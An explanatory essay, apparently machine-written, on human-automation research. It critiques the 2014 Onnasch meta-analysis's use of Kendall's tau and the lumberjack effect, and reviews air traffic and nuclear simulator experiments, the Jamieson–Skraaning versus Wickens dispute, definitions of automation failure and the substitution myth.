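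Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results. A conventional meta-analysis would average the experiments' effect sizes, such as the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, but few of the original papers reported them. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one ranked higher; otherwise they tied. A difference was significant if one that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20 when the conditions were really equivalent. The researchers then measured how well this ranking agreed with a ranking of the same conditions by how automated they were.

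### What Kendall's tau measures

Their measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of conditions is concordant if the one with more automation also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. In the version that allows for ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *S*)

Here *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, *A* is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *S* is the number that differ in score. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

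Suppose an experimenter tests the diagnosing, recommending and acting pumps and records how much of the time each keeps patients' breathing within safe limits. The acting pump does significantly better than the other two, which don't differ significantly and so count as tied. All three pairs differ in automation, but only two differ in score, and in both the more automated pump scores higher. Tau is therefore 2/√(3 × 2), or .816. If the experimenter adds the alerting pump, and it ties with the diagnosing and recommending pumps but does worse than the acting pump, tau is 3/√(6 × 3), or .707.

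Neither calculation uses the size of the acting pump's advantage. The table shows the percentage of time that patients' breathing stayed within safe limits in four invented experiments.

| Experiment | Diagnosing | Recommending | Acting | Significant differences | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from the acting pump | 90 | 90 | 92 | Acting pump against each of the others | .816 |
| Large gain from the acting pump | 60 | 60 | 95 | Acting pump against each of the others | .816 |
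| Small gain at each step, very many nurses | 90 | 91 | 92 | All | 1 |
| Large gain at each step, very few nurses | 60 | 75 | 90 | None | 0 |

A hospital would care far more about the last experiment's 30-point gain than the third's 2-point gain, but the third gets the highest possible tau and the last gets zero. The number of conditions also affects tau. An experiment with two conditions can only produce −1, 0 or 1, so any significant difference, however small, counts as a perfect correlation.

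Onnasch and her colleagues report 59 taus for single experiments, and most look like products of this method. Ignoring the signs, four are .707 and four are .816, though .816 can also come from four conditions that split into two tied pairs. Another 21 are exactly zero. Fifteen more are .837, .913 or 1, which are also typical when there are only a few conditions, with or without ties. The remaining 15 have other values.

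Ranking manual control as 0 also makes a positive tau ambiguous, because it can mean either that more automation is better than less or only that some is better than none. If nurses do equally well with the alerting, diagnosing and recommending pumps, and significantly worse with no pump, tau is again .707. That would be good evidence for using some automation, but it would give a designer no reason to prefer the recommending pump to the alerting one.

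### Results for performance, workload and awareness

The overall figures are unweighted averages of the taus, so an experiment with a dozen participants counts as much as one with a hundred. The table shows in how many experiments each measure rose, fell or hardly changed as the degree of automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Rose | Little or no relation | Fell | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
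| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | .51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.34 |
| Performance on a second task, routine | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | .29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.29 |

Every average is in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit for routine performance is the most consistent and the least surprising, since engineers seldom build automation that they expect to make performance worse. Onnasch and her colleagues remark that nobody would use such a system.

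On the other measures, results varied more between experiments than the pooled figures show. In four of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, performance did not decline, and in one of those four it improved. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, people with more automation even reported a heavier workload. Only three experiments measured how people did on a second task after the automation had failed, and none found that this was related to the degree of automation.

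The researchers tested whether each average differed from zero using one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This choice is defensible because they had stated their prediction in advance. For return-to-manual performance, *p* was .03, but a two-tailed test would double each *p* value, leaving only routine performance below the usual threshold of .05.

The workload result is weaker than the published *p* value suggests. The table lists a *t* statistic of −1.284 from 12 experiments and a *p* value of .056, given as .05 in the text, but the correct one-tailed value is about .11. The average therefore provides little evidence that people feel less burdened as automation increases, although the researchers warn that the results were mixed.

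The figures for routine performance on a second task contain another slip. The overall tau is .03 in the text but .291 in the table. The table must be right, because the text also describes three strong positive correlations and five zeros, and eight such values can't average as little as .03.

Onnasch and her colleagues also asked whether people take over badly because they have lost situation awareness. They pointed to two experiments that found a loss of awareness and, in their view, had the strongest trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance. But their table includes an experiment with a stronger trade-off, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in which tau was 1 for routine performance, −1 for return-to-manual performance and 0 for situation awareness. People who relied on more automation did worse when they had to take over, but the measures of awareness did not detect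 a loss. The measures may have missed it, or something else may have impaired performance.

### The critical boundary

The meta-analysis's clearest advice for designers concerns the step from analysing information to selecting an action, which for the pumps is the step from diagnosing to recommending. Onnasch and her colleagues separately averaged the taus from six experiments in which the automation crossed this boundary. The average was .68 for routine performance, compared with .51 for all the experiments, and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with −.34.

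They explained this by the generation effect, which would preserve people's awareness only as long as they chose the actions themselves.

The correlation of −.90 for return-to-manual performance comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four didn't measure it. The taus for those two in the printed table are −.816 and −1, which average −.91. The same three researchers, Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, ran both experiments, and two of them later co-wrote the meta-analysis. That isn't improper, but similar tasks and procedures could have produced similar results, so another group would have to repeat the finding before anyone could call it general.

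These two experiments also strongly influence the overall result. The average for return-to-manual performance in the other seven is about −.17. Any average shrinks if we remove two of its three strongest values, but a designer who reads that nine experiments support the effect should know how much depends on one group's work.

The evidence for the explanation is even weaker. If choosing an action preserves situation awareness, we would expect a greater loss where the machine took over the choice. Three of the six experiments measured awareness. One found a loss, with a tau of −.707, and the other two found none, so the average is about −.24. That is slightly closer to zero than the average for all 11 experiments that measured awareness.

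Onnasch and her colleagues found the boundary while looking for what might explain why the experiments differed. They also considered practice before the experiment, the participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the design of the displays, but none of these seemed to matter. When researchers examine several factors in a small set of studies, one may stand out by chance. They also said they had too little data to conclude that good displays don't help people recover from failures.

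The boundary may still be real. It fits the generation effect, and it separates two activities that designers can tell apart fairly easily. But the meta-analysis supports testing the boundary more than it supports relying on it in design.

### Whether middle levels are best

Onnasch and her colleagues rejected the popular advice to prefer middle levels, arguing that every increase in the degree of automation seems to raise the risk of a poor takeover, so no level provides the benefits without added risk. If takeovers are a serious concern, they advised that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

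The rejection is hard to reconcile with the advice. If most of the harm came from crossing the critical boundary, the best place to stop automating would be just before it, for example at the diagnosing pump. That is a middle level, though a more specific one than in the usual advice.

Kendall's tau can't show whether most of the harm comes at the critical boundary, between diagnosing and recommending. Suppose that after a breakdown, nurses do equally well if they had been using the alerting or diagnosing pump, and equally badly if they had been using the recommending or acting pump. The whole loss then comes at the critical boundary, and tau is −.816. But tau is also −.816 if an experimenter tests only the last three pumps and nurses do worse only after using the acting one, which puts the whole loss one step later.

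The researchers acknowledged that they had few experiments and only ranks to work with, so they couldn't tell whether the trade-off was linear. They also thought that coding each difference as significant or not might have led them to underestimate some trends. Students took part in most of the experiments.

### Two air traffic experiments from 2025

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students at the University of Western Australia controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them over as they left, and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close together.

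Half the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The student had to work out whether the aircraft would come too close and, if so, order one to climb. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which ordered the climb by itself. Both kinds dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the student had to notice and resolve without help.

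The students with more automation were on average 12.1 seconds slower to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, an effect size of 0.46 standard deviations. If response times in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen student with more automation would be slower than one with less about 63% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

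The method of the 2014 meta-analysis would code the difference in response time as a tau of −1, because there are only two conditions and the difference is significant, and it would code the result for accuracy as 0. Neither number would show a designer the 12 seconds, which might be trivial if the aircraft are several minutes apart but serious if they are about to collide.

The experiment compares automation on either side of the critical boundary, but it doesn't isolate the effect of automating the choice of action. The lower degree supports acquisition and analysis, while the higher one both selects the action and carries it out. Separating the two would have required a third group whose automation recommended a climb and left the student to order it. The experiment also didn't measure situation awareness or routine success in detecting conflicts, so it tested only part of the lumberjack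 effect. When the automation failed, it missed one conflict and then carried on with the next. The student had to catch an omission rather than take over the whole task, so these failures were not breakdowns in the meta-analysis's sense.

Griffiths and colleagues mainly wanted to predict these lapses from how the students felt. Every three minutes, they paused the simulation and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on ten-point scales. For every point that a student's workload rose above his or her own average, the student was about 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. When trust was higher, a student was 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict.

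Students missed more of the automation's failures when they felt busier than usual, which complicates the usual explanation for bad takeovers. If more automation had reduced their workload substantially, it might have helped them notice failures and offset some of the harm. But workload was only slightly lower with more automation, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The results also didn't match those of an earlier experiment by the same researchers with the higher degree of automation. There, students who trusted the automation more than usual were slower to respond, and workload made no difference. The researchers recruited similar students and used the same automation in both experiments, so even small changes in procedure or mood may affect which states predict performance. However, they found no evidence that these states predicted performance differently at the two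 degrees of automation.

Researchers at the same university gave 192 participants a similar task in which the automation failed only once. Some participants had only the highlighting, some had only the automatic resolution, and some had both. The table compares each group's miss rate for the failure with that of the group that had only the automatic resolution.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
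|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | Basis for comparison |
| Both | Automatic resolution | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Participants who had only highlighting, the lower degree of automation, were far more likely to miss its failure, which is the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers suggest that people relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so they had little reason to examine a pair of aircraft that wasn't highlighted.

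Highlighting also helped when it kept working. Participants with both kinds of automation detected a failure of the automatic resolution 23.6 seconds faster than those with automatic resolution alone. The highlighted pair was still on the screen to show them that a conflict might need their attention.

The difference between the two Australian experiments may come partly from the number of failures. After one unhighlighted conflict, people know that the highlighting can miss things, and they tend to detect later failures better than the first. Griffiths and colleagues' students had six chances to learn this, while participants in the other experiment had none. If so, researchers who average over several failures may underestimate the danger of a system that almost never fails, including one with a low degree of automation.

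For the hospital, this weakens the advice to automate the gathering and interpretation of information as fully as possible and leave the choice of dose to the nurse. A nurse who has always been able to rely on the pump's alerts may check a patient's breathing only when the pump highlights a reading. If it misses a problem, she won't know that she needs to reconsider the dose, even though that decision is still hers at this level of automation.

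### Newer meta-analyses

Later meta-analyses have used effect sizes, but on narrower or different questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This makes it more plausible that a loss of awareness would harm a takeover, but it doesn't establish that more automation causes such a loss, a link the 2014 results leave in doubt.

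*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analyses 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare manual driving with SAE Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. To combine questionnaires, reaction tests and physical signs such as heart rate, Vasta and Biondi converted the differences to a common scale based on standard deviations. Large differences therefore counted for more than small ones, which was not possible in the 2014 analysis.

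Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly between driving with the automation on and driving with it off. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when it was on. Because the analysis compared only these two conditions, it can't show what happens as the degree of automation rises further. It also didn't cover how well drivers took over from the automation.

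Vasta and Biondi found the shift in attention that the lumberjack explanation predicts, but no measurable drop in workload. Drivers might fill the time that automation frees with other activities, or supervising the car might be about as demanding as driving it. In either case, a designer who measured only workload would miss that drivers were looking at the road less, and could conclude that Level 2 had changed little for them.

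## Whether the findings hold outside the laboratory

Students were the only participants in 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and her colleagues pooled, and most of the tasks were simple enough to learn in a few hours. Nuclear operators and airline pilots have years of practice, colleagues to consult and written procedures for many emergencies. Any of these might help them recover from a failure that a student could not handle. Experience could also make them worse at recovering if they have stopped checking the automation after years of it working reliably.

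Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect extends to such work. They have argued about it with Wickens, Onnasch and others since 2018, and much of the dispute concerns a single experiment with eight crews.

### The four experiments without students

Jamieson and Skraaning took the four exceptions out of the meta-analysis and listed their results separately. The figures are Kendall's taus. A positive value means the measure rose with more automation, and 0 means no significant relation.

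| Participants | Routine performance | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes, outside their own speciality | −.816 | 0 on both |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario, with some relevant expertise | 0 | 0 on the only one |
| Air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 on all five |
| Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator | 1 | None |

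Only the pilots did better with more automation, and none of the experiments found that it reduced awareness or made takeovers worse. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for predicting the effects of levels of automation in complex work. They add that without these four experiments, the meta-analysis would presumably predict students' results even better.

But the zeros are weak evidence that automation had no effect. Only six people took part in the drone experiment, and the futuristic one had three in each condition. People in the futuristic scenario did worse with high automation, but this counts as 0 because the *p* value of .07 just misses the usual threshold. The 20 controllers did better with an automated aid than without it when it was reliable (*p* = .01), and tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable (*p* = .14). This is roughly the lumberjack pattern,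 which is hard to reconcile with a row of zeros. The controllers' experiment also didn't measure situation awareness directly, so its zero for awareness must come from an indirect sign.

Only the controllers and pilots did tasks close to their own jobs. Someone designing a control room in 2014 therefore had two relevant experiments out of 18, and only one of those had a result for takeovers.

### Automated procedures in nuclear simulators

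Jamieson and Skraaning looked for more evidence in experiments that other researchers ran in 2002. Nuclear operators work through written procedures step by step, and a computerised procedure system can do part of this work for them. The experimenters compared versions of such a system with different degrees of automation. They weren't trying to test the lumberjack effect, which got its name later.

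One experiment used a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF. People worked more efficiently with the automated procedures in routine conditions, but automation had no significant effect on how they handled failures, on their awareness or on their workload. The experiment may have missed the expected harm, however. The published statistics imply only about six participants if each of them used all three versions of the system. They also worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system, so anyone who ignored the automation could hardly have suffered from depending on it.

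The participants in the EDF experiment were also probably not licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but in a summary table as licensed operators. No published account confirms either description. The first is more likely to be right, because it explicitly distinguishes the engineers from licensed operators and because Jamieson and Skraaning give it as a reason why the experiment might have missed an effect. The EDF results therefore shouldn't count as evidence about licensed operators.

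The other experiment took place at the Halden Reactor Project, whose researchers had also run the 1998 study of types of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the results 18 years after the experiment, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed three-person crews each worked through four scenarios in a full-scope simulator, once with manual procedures and once with each of three degrees of automation.

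Every scenario had the same structure:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, which meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system couldn't go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve.
2. A disturbance, such as the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
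3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload, how fast they responded or how well they dealt with the failure. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, and the trend accounted for 30% of the variation in scores. But the operators reported worse cooperation with the automation, and more difficulty staying in the loop, as its degree increased.

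In 2009, Halden researchers looked for out-of-the-loop episodes more directly, using much more automation. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring. Operators who were unfamiliar with such a system helped when something failed. A process expert pressed buttons to record when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and when it recovered. The researchers combined these records with awareness and performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. Experts screened the possible episodes and judged that the crew had been in the loop in 127 and probably out of it in 17.

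The experts then examined the 17 probable episodes more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning report the overall conclusion, that the expected loss of performance was absent, but not how the experts explained each case. The result is striking because the operators were new to the system. But the researchers didn't vary the level of automation, so they couldn't tell whether crews would have done better with less of it. Their method was also better at rejecting suspected episodes than at finding hidden ones. If a crew lost track of what the plant was doing while nothing went wrong, the experts might have had nothing to examine.

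### Five objections to the valve experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They agreed that the meta-analysis had included too few professionals in realistic settings, but raised five objections to treating the valve experiment as a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

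Their main objection was that the stuck valve was a failure of the plant, whereas they take the lumberjack effect to concern failures of the support system itself. For a proper test, the procedure system would have had to shut down, recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical. The difference is like that between a blocked tube in an infusion pump and pump software that recommends the wrong dose. More automation might well help a nurse deal with a blocked tube, because the pump could show her where to look.

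This objection is partly right. The crews didn't have to recognise and reject bad advice, and following bad advice is one of the main dangers of relying on a machine. But the procedure system stopped when the valve stuck, so the crews lost some of its help just as they had a problem to solve. A longer dispute followed over whether this was an automation failure.

Wickens and colleagues were right that the crews' experiment couldn't show a trade-off, since it didn't measure routine performance. It could still test whether people with more automation cope worse when something fails. The EDF experiment measured both and found a benefit in routine performance and no harm when something failed, but it tested only six people, each working alone, so it can't make up for the measure missing from the crews' experiment.

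The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with experts'. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator who knew the plant well might also score well despite having lost track of what was happening in the scenario. Because the ratings came at the end, an operator who had been confused for ten minutes and then worked out the problem could get full marks.

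Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire as a compromise, because stopping the simulation to ask questions would have disrupted the work. Halden researchers had earlier tracked operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the right displays, and the results correlated moderately with those of a method that did interrupt the simulation. The questionnaire was supposed to capture some of the same information with less effort. But evidence for the eye-tracking method doesn't validate the questionnaire, whose questions cover something different. Jamieson and Skraaning fairly reply that the 2014 meta-analysis also included indirect measures of awareness, but that is a reason to doubt some of its results too, rather than to trust the questionnaire. The reported rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect, though its weakness isn't evidence that awareness fell.

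Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few. Suppose researchers compare two versions of a system by having every crew use both, and calculate the difference for each crew. With eight crews, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference is nearly 1.2 times the standard deviation of those differences. If it were 0.46 times the standard deviation, they would need about 40 crews. (In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, the students' delay was 0.46 standard deviations, although there the standard deviation was of response times and not of differences between them.)

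Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the experiment's statistical power might have been somewhat low. They then added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation raised the power to .94. The effects remained far from significant (*p* = .78 for response time and .70 for task performance). This answers much of the objection, but the .94 applies only to effects of an assumed size, and the analysis could still miss smaller ones. The added data make a big effect unlikely, but a designer would need a confidence interval in seconds to know how much delay the data rule out.

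The fifth objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' ratings. The ratings were statistically reliable, and the questions came closer to the out-of-the-loop problem than anything else in the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that people may dislike a system because it is new or because they distrust automation generally, and that the lumberjack effect concerns performance rather than feelings. They are right that the ratings can't establish a loss of performance. But experienced operators may notice that they are nearing their limits before their performance drops, so a hospital or plant would be unwise to ignore similar complaints.

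A defender of the lumberjack effect later raised a sixth problem. Every scenario involved a stuck relief valve, so crews probably expected one after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the disturbances differed, that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that some crews never found the solution. Random order prevents one degree of automation from always coming last, but it doesn't make a repeated fault surprising again. Each crew could meet the fault for the first time in only one scenario, which leaves an average of two crews for each degree of automation. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the first failure of a system that people have learned to trust, which is the case that worries designers most.

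### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson asked whether the valve experiment had involved the right kind of failure. They argue that definitions of automation failure have been too narrow or too broad to test predictions properly, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definitions. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published 15 commentaries on the article.

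Their taxonomy has three categories of failure that start with the automation, and a separate one for human and organisational slips, such as switching a system off by accident:

- **Elementary failures** are isolated faults in the automation, such as a loss of power or a programming error.
- **Systemic failures** arise from the way sensors, equipment and automatic functions work together. For example, the automation may respond correctly to a false reading.
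- **Interaction breakdowns** occur when the design doesn't suit the people who use it, for instance because the automation changes mode without making this clear.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show why the choice of definition matters. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the logic of MCAS, a system intended to push the aircraft's nose down near a stall. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this while those conditions held. In both crashes the sensor reading was false.

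MCAS followed its rules, so on a narrow definition the automation hadn't failed. The designers had expected pilots to treat any fundamental failure of MCAS as a familiar problem with a standard checklist. But the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, and the pilots were diagnosing those when MCAS began to act. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a human observer would have known that an aircraft can't be stalling throughout a normal climb, but MCAS had no way to make that inference. They also argue that operators care about what the automation does for them, so they regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation, even if the cause is a sensor that engineers would count as a separate part.

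By that standard, the stuck valve at Halden was an automation failure, because it stopped the procedure system from continuing. Defenders of the lumberjack effect have good reason to accept this. Wickens and colleagues cite aviation accident reports as a sign that the effect matters in practice, and in many such accidents the automation acted on bad information or in conditions its designers hadn't foreseen. Defenders can't count those accidents in favour of the effect and then exclude the valve experiment because only the plant had failed. At least one defender, who rejects the experiment on other grounds, agrees that the valve failure was representative of many real ones.

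A definition of automation failure can also be too broad to use in experiments. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to place failures within the whole system of people and machines. That may be the best way to investigate an accident, since training, staffing and management all affect what operators can do. But if every bad outcome involving automation counts as an automation failure, an experimenter cannot create one kind of failure and compare it with another. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted categories specific enough to use in experiments, and they admit that realistic simulators can reproduce only part of an organisation.

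Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the different categories of failure. Critics raised this in 2024, and Skraaning and Jamieson agreed, adding that experiments on systemic failures were under way at Halden. There is little earlier work on such failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments for the exchange and found that only two of the 93 they could classify used systemic failures. Most of the 93 used a car that entered an unexpected or hidden mode.

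Experiments also tend to make failures unrealistically random. In a typical study, the automation misses a fixed number of aircraft for no apparent reason, so people can learn how often it fails but not when. A nurse who has used the same patient monitor for years may know that its finger sensor can misread blood oxygen when a patient's hands are cold, and check those patients herself. If professionals can often anticipate failures, experiments with random ones will exaggerate how badly they take over when the automation fails. Such experience wouldn't help with a failure nobody has seen before, as in the 737 MAX.

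### How to test for no effect

The valve experiment also raised the question of how to interpret a result that isn't statistically significant, which may mean either that automation has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. One commentator proposed using Bayesian statistics to distinguish these possibilities, both in new experiments and in a reanalysis of the earlier experiments on professionals.

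The proposal relies on the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. To measure the evidence for no effect, a researcher would calculate:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. On the scale the commentator gives, a value above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong. Unlike a *p* value, a Bayes factor can support the conclusion that automation makes no difference.

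"There is an effect" isn't precise enough to give the data a probability, so the researcher also has to say how large the effect might be. Suppose the observed difference in crews' average response time between more and less automation is exactly zero, with a standard error of 10 seconds. If the researcher describes the possible effects by a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of *s* seconds, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is √(1 + *s*²/10²).

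| Typical size of effect assumed (*s*) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.4 |
| 30 seconds | 3.2 |
| 60 seconds | 6.1 |

Every row of the table uses the same data. They are moderate evidence against an effect that is typically as large as a minute, but almost no evidence for or against one of around 10 seconds. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the choice of assumptions is too subjective, and the table shows that this choice can change the conclusion. The same ambiguity exists without Bayesian statistics. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the lumberjack effect is trivially small outside the laboratory, and Wickens and colleagues reply that the question is open, but they may agree about the data. The defenders of the effect would have to say how large a delay they expect in a control room before anyone could show that they were wrong.

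### Accidents and untrained users

Defenders of the lumberjack effect can also point to real accidents. In 2019, Gawron collected 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. A later analysis attributed 58% of them at least partly to pilots who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness, 27% to confusion about the automation and 36% to difficulty directing it. Some cases fell into more than one category. These cases show that experienced professionals do have out-of-the-loop problems, and a simulator experiment with eight crews cannot disprove that.

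The cases in Gawron's list don't show that the problems get worse as the degree of automation rises. The list contains only cases in which automation was involved, so we can't use it to estimate how many accidents pilots would have had with less automation, or how many the automation prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need the number of flights with each degree of automation and the number of accidents in each group. They would also have to allow for airlines using different automation on different aircraft and routes.

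In driving, Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis supports the part of the explanation that concerns attention but does not test takeovers. Laboratory results are more relevant to drivers than to nuclear operators because most drivers have had no training in how their car's automation works, and they drive without a crew or a written procedure. A student who has practised for an hour may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for someone who has just bought a new car, though a poor one for a licensed operator.

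*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how levels of automation affect workload and trust in a simulated nuclear plant. Measuring workload and trust cannot replace testing how licensed crews perform after the system fails.

Generative AI makes it even harder to define a good takeover. Someone can ask a chatbot to gather information about a dispute with her landlord, interpret it, recommend a response and write the letter. If the chatbot can also send the letter, it has automated all four stages for a user with no legal training. To measure return-to-manual performance, experimenters have to teach people to do the task by hand, but this user may never have been able to do it and so may have no manual skill to lose. A more useful test would be whether she notices when the advice is wrong, and the nuclear experiments provide no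 evidence about that.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether the lumberjack effect holds for nuclear crews by comparing two versions of a procedure system in a full-scope simulator. One would check whether the conditions for each step were met and leave the crew to choose the next step. The other would also recommend the next step. Crews would carry out the steps themselves in both versions, so any difference would come from automating the choice and not the action. The crews would first use their version long enough to trust it, while the researchers measured their routine performance.

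Each crew would then face a single failure without warning. For half the crews using each version, the procedure system would falsely report that a valve had closed. For the other half, a valve would stick and halt the procedure, as at Halden. Shortly before the failure, a colleague could telephone to ask for a few current readings, which would test the crew's awareness of the plant's actual state without stopping the simulation.

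A crew can be surprised only once, so each crew could serve in only one of the four groups, and the experiment would need many more crews than Halden had. The researchers would need about 17 crews in each group, or 68 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between the two versions after either kind of failure. To detect a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, they would need about 300 in all. No single laboratory is likely to recruit so many, but licensed crews already train regularly in simulators, and several plants could add the same scenario to that training.

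Before seeing results, both sides would have to agree on the shortest delay that matters for safety. Suppose they chose 30 seconds. If the 95% confidence interval for the extra delay with more automation ran from 40 to 90 seconds, the lumberjack effect would be real and important in this setting. If it ran from 5 to 20 seconds, the effect would be real but too small to affect the design. If it ran from −20 to 70 seconds, they would need to test more crews.

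If crews with the recommending version were much slower after the false report but not after the stuck valve, Wickens and colleagues would be right that the Halden experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. If those crews instead did better in routine use and had no important delay after either failure, Jamieson and Skraaning would have the evidence they have lacked, and plant designers could automate the choice of steps without expecting crews to take over less well after these failures.

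## Whether a machine can take over a function without changing the rest

The substitution myth, a term coined by Sarter, Woods and Billings in 1997, is the belief that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the parts left to people. Designers who believe it would expect that if the acting pump took over adjusting the dose, the nurse would still notice and interpret slow breathing as well as before, and could still set a dose herself if the pump broke down.

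Hardly anyone openly defends the myth that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. Its critics say that designers assume it without noticing whenever they divide work by comparing what people and machines are good at.

### Dekker and Woods's argument

Dekker and Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002), turned this complaint into a case against allocating functions at all. Their argument, which Dekker developed in a 2005 book, runs roughly as follows:

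1. To allocate functions, a designer compares people with machines on a single list of abilities, and the language of that list comes from technology.
2. The comparison assumes that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses.
3. In fact, making use of a computer's strength gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected.
4. The comparison therefore describes people as they were before the change, not as they will be afterwards.
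5. Designers should stop asking who does what, and ask how people and machines can get along together.

The complaint about language has some force. The Fitts list begins with the ability to detect small amounts of "visual or acoustic energy", which describes a nurse listening to a patient's breathing in the same terms as a microphone. Critics argued that if a designer can describe a function exactly, a machine can probably perform it, so people keep only the functions that nobody can describe. Fitts noticed the same problem in 1962. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list never reduced people to machines, since it included human abilities such as inductive reasoning, which nobody had built into a machine. But that defence implies that part of the human column is only a record of what engineers couldn't yet do. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that machine learning has since given computers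 a form of induction.

Functions also have no natural size, as *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) points out in summarising this literature. The nurse is better at "keeping the patient safe and comfortable", while the pump is better at "halving the dose within ten seconds of a low reading". A designer can therefore get either answer by choosing how broadly to define the function.

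The assumption that abilities stay fixed matters most. Suppose the manufacturer tests nurses, finds that the pump sets doses better than they do, and automates the job. A year later a sensor fails and the nurses have to take over. They have hardly set a dose since the test, so the results that justified automating the job are no longer an accurate measure of their skill.

Designers should still ask who does what. If an allocation changes people's abilities, the designer has to predict the changes and perhaps allocate the work differently. The nurse and the pump can't coordinate on the dose until someone has decided which of them may change it. Even in coactive design, designers list who could perform each part of a task.

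### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already explained how such weaknesses arise. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them every task that the designer can't think how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

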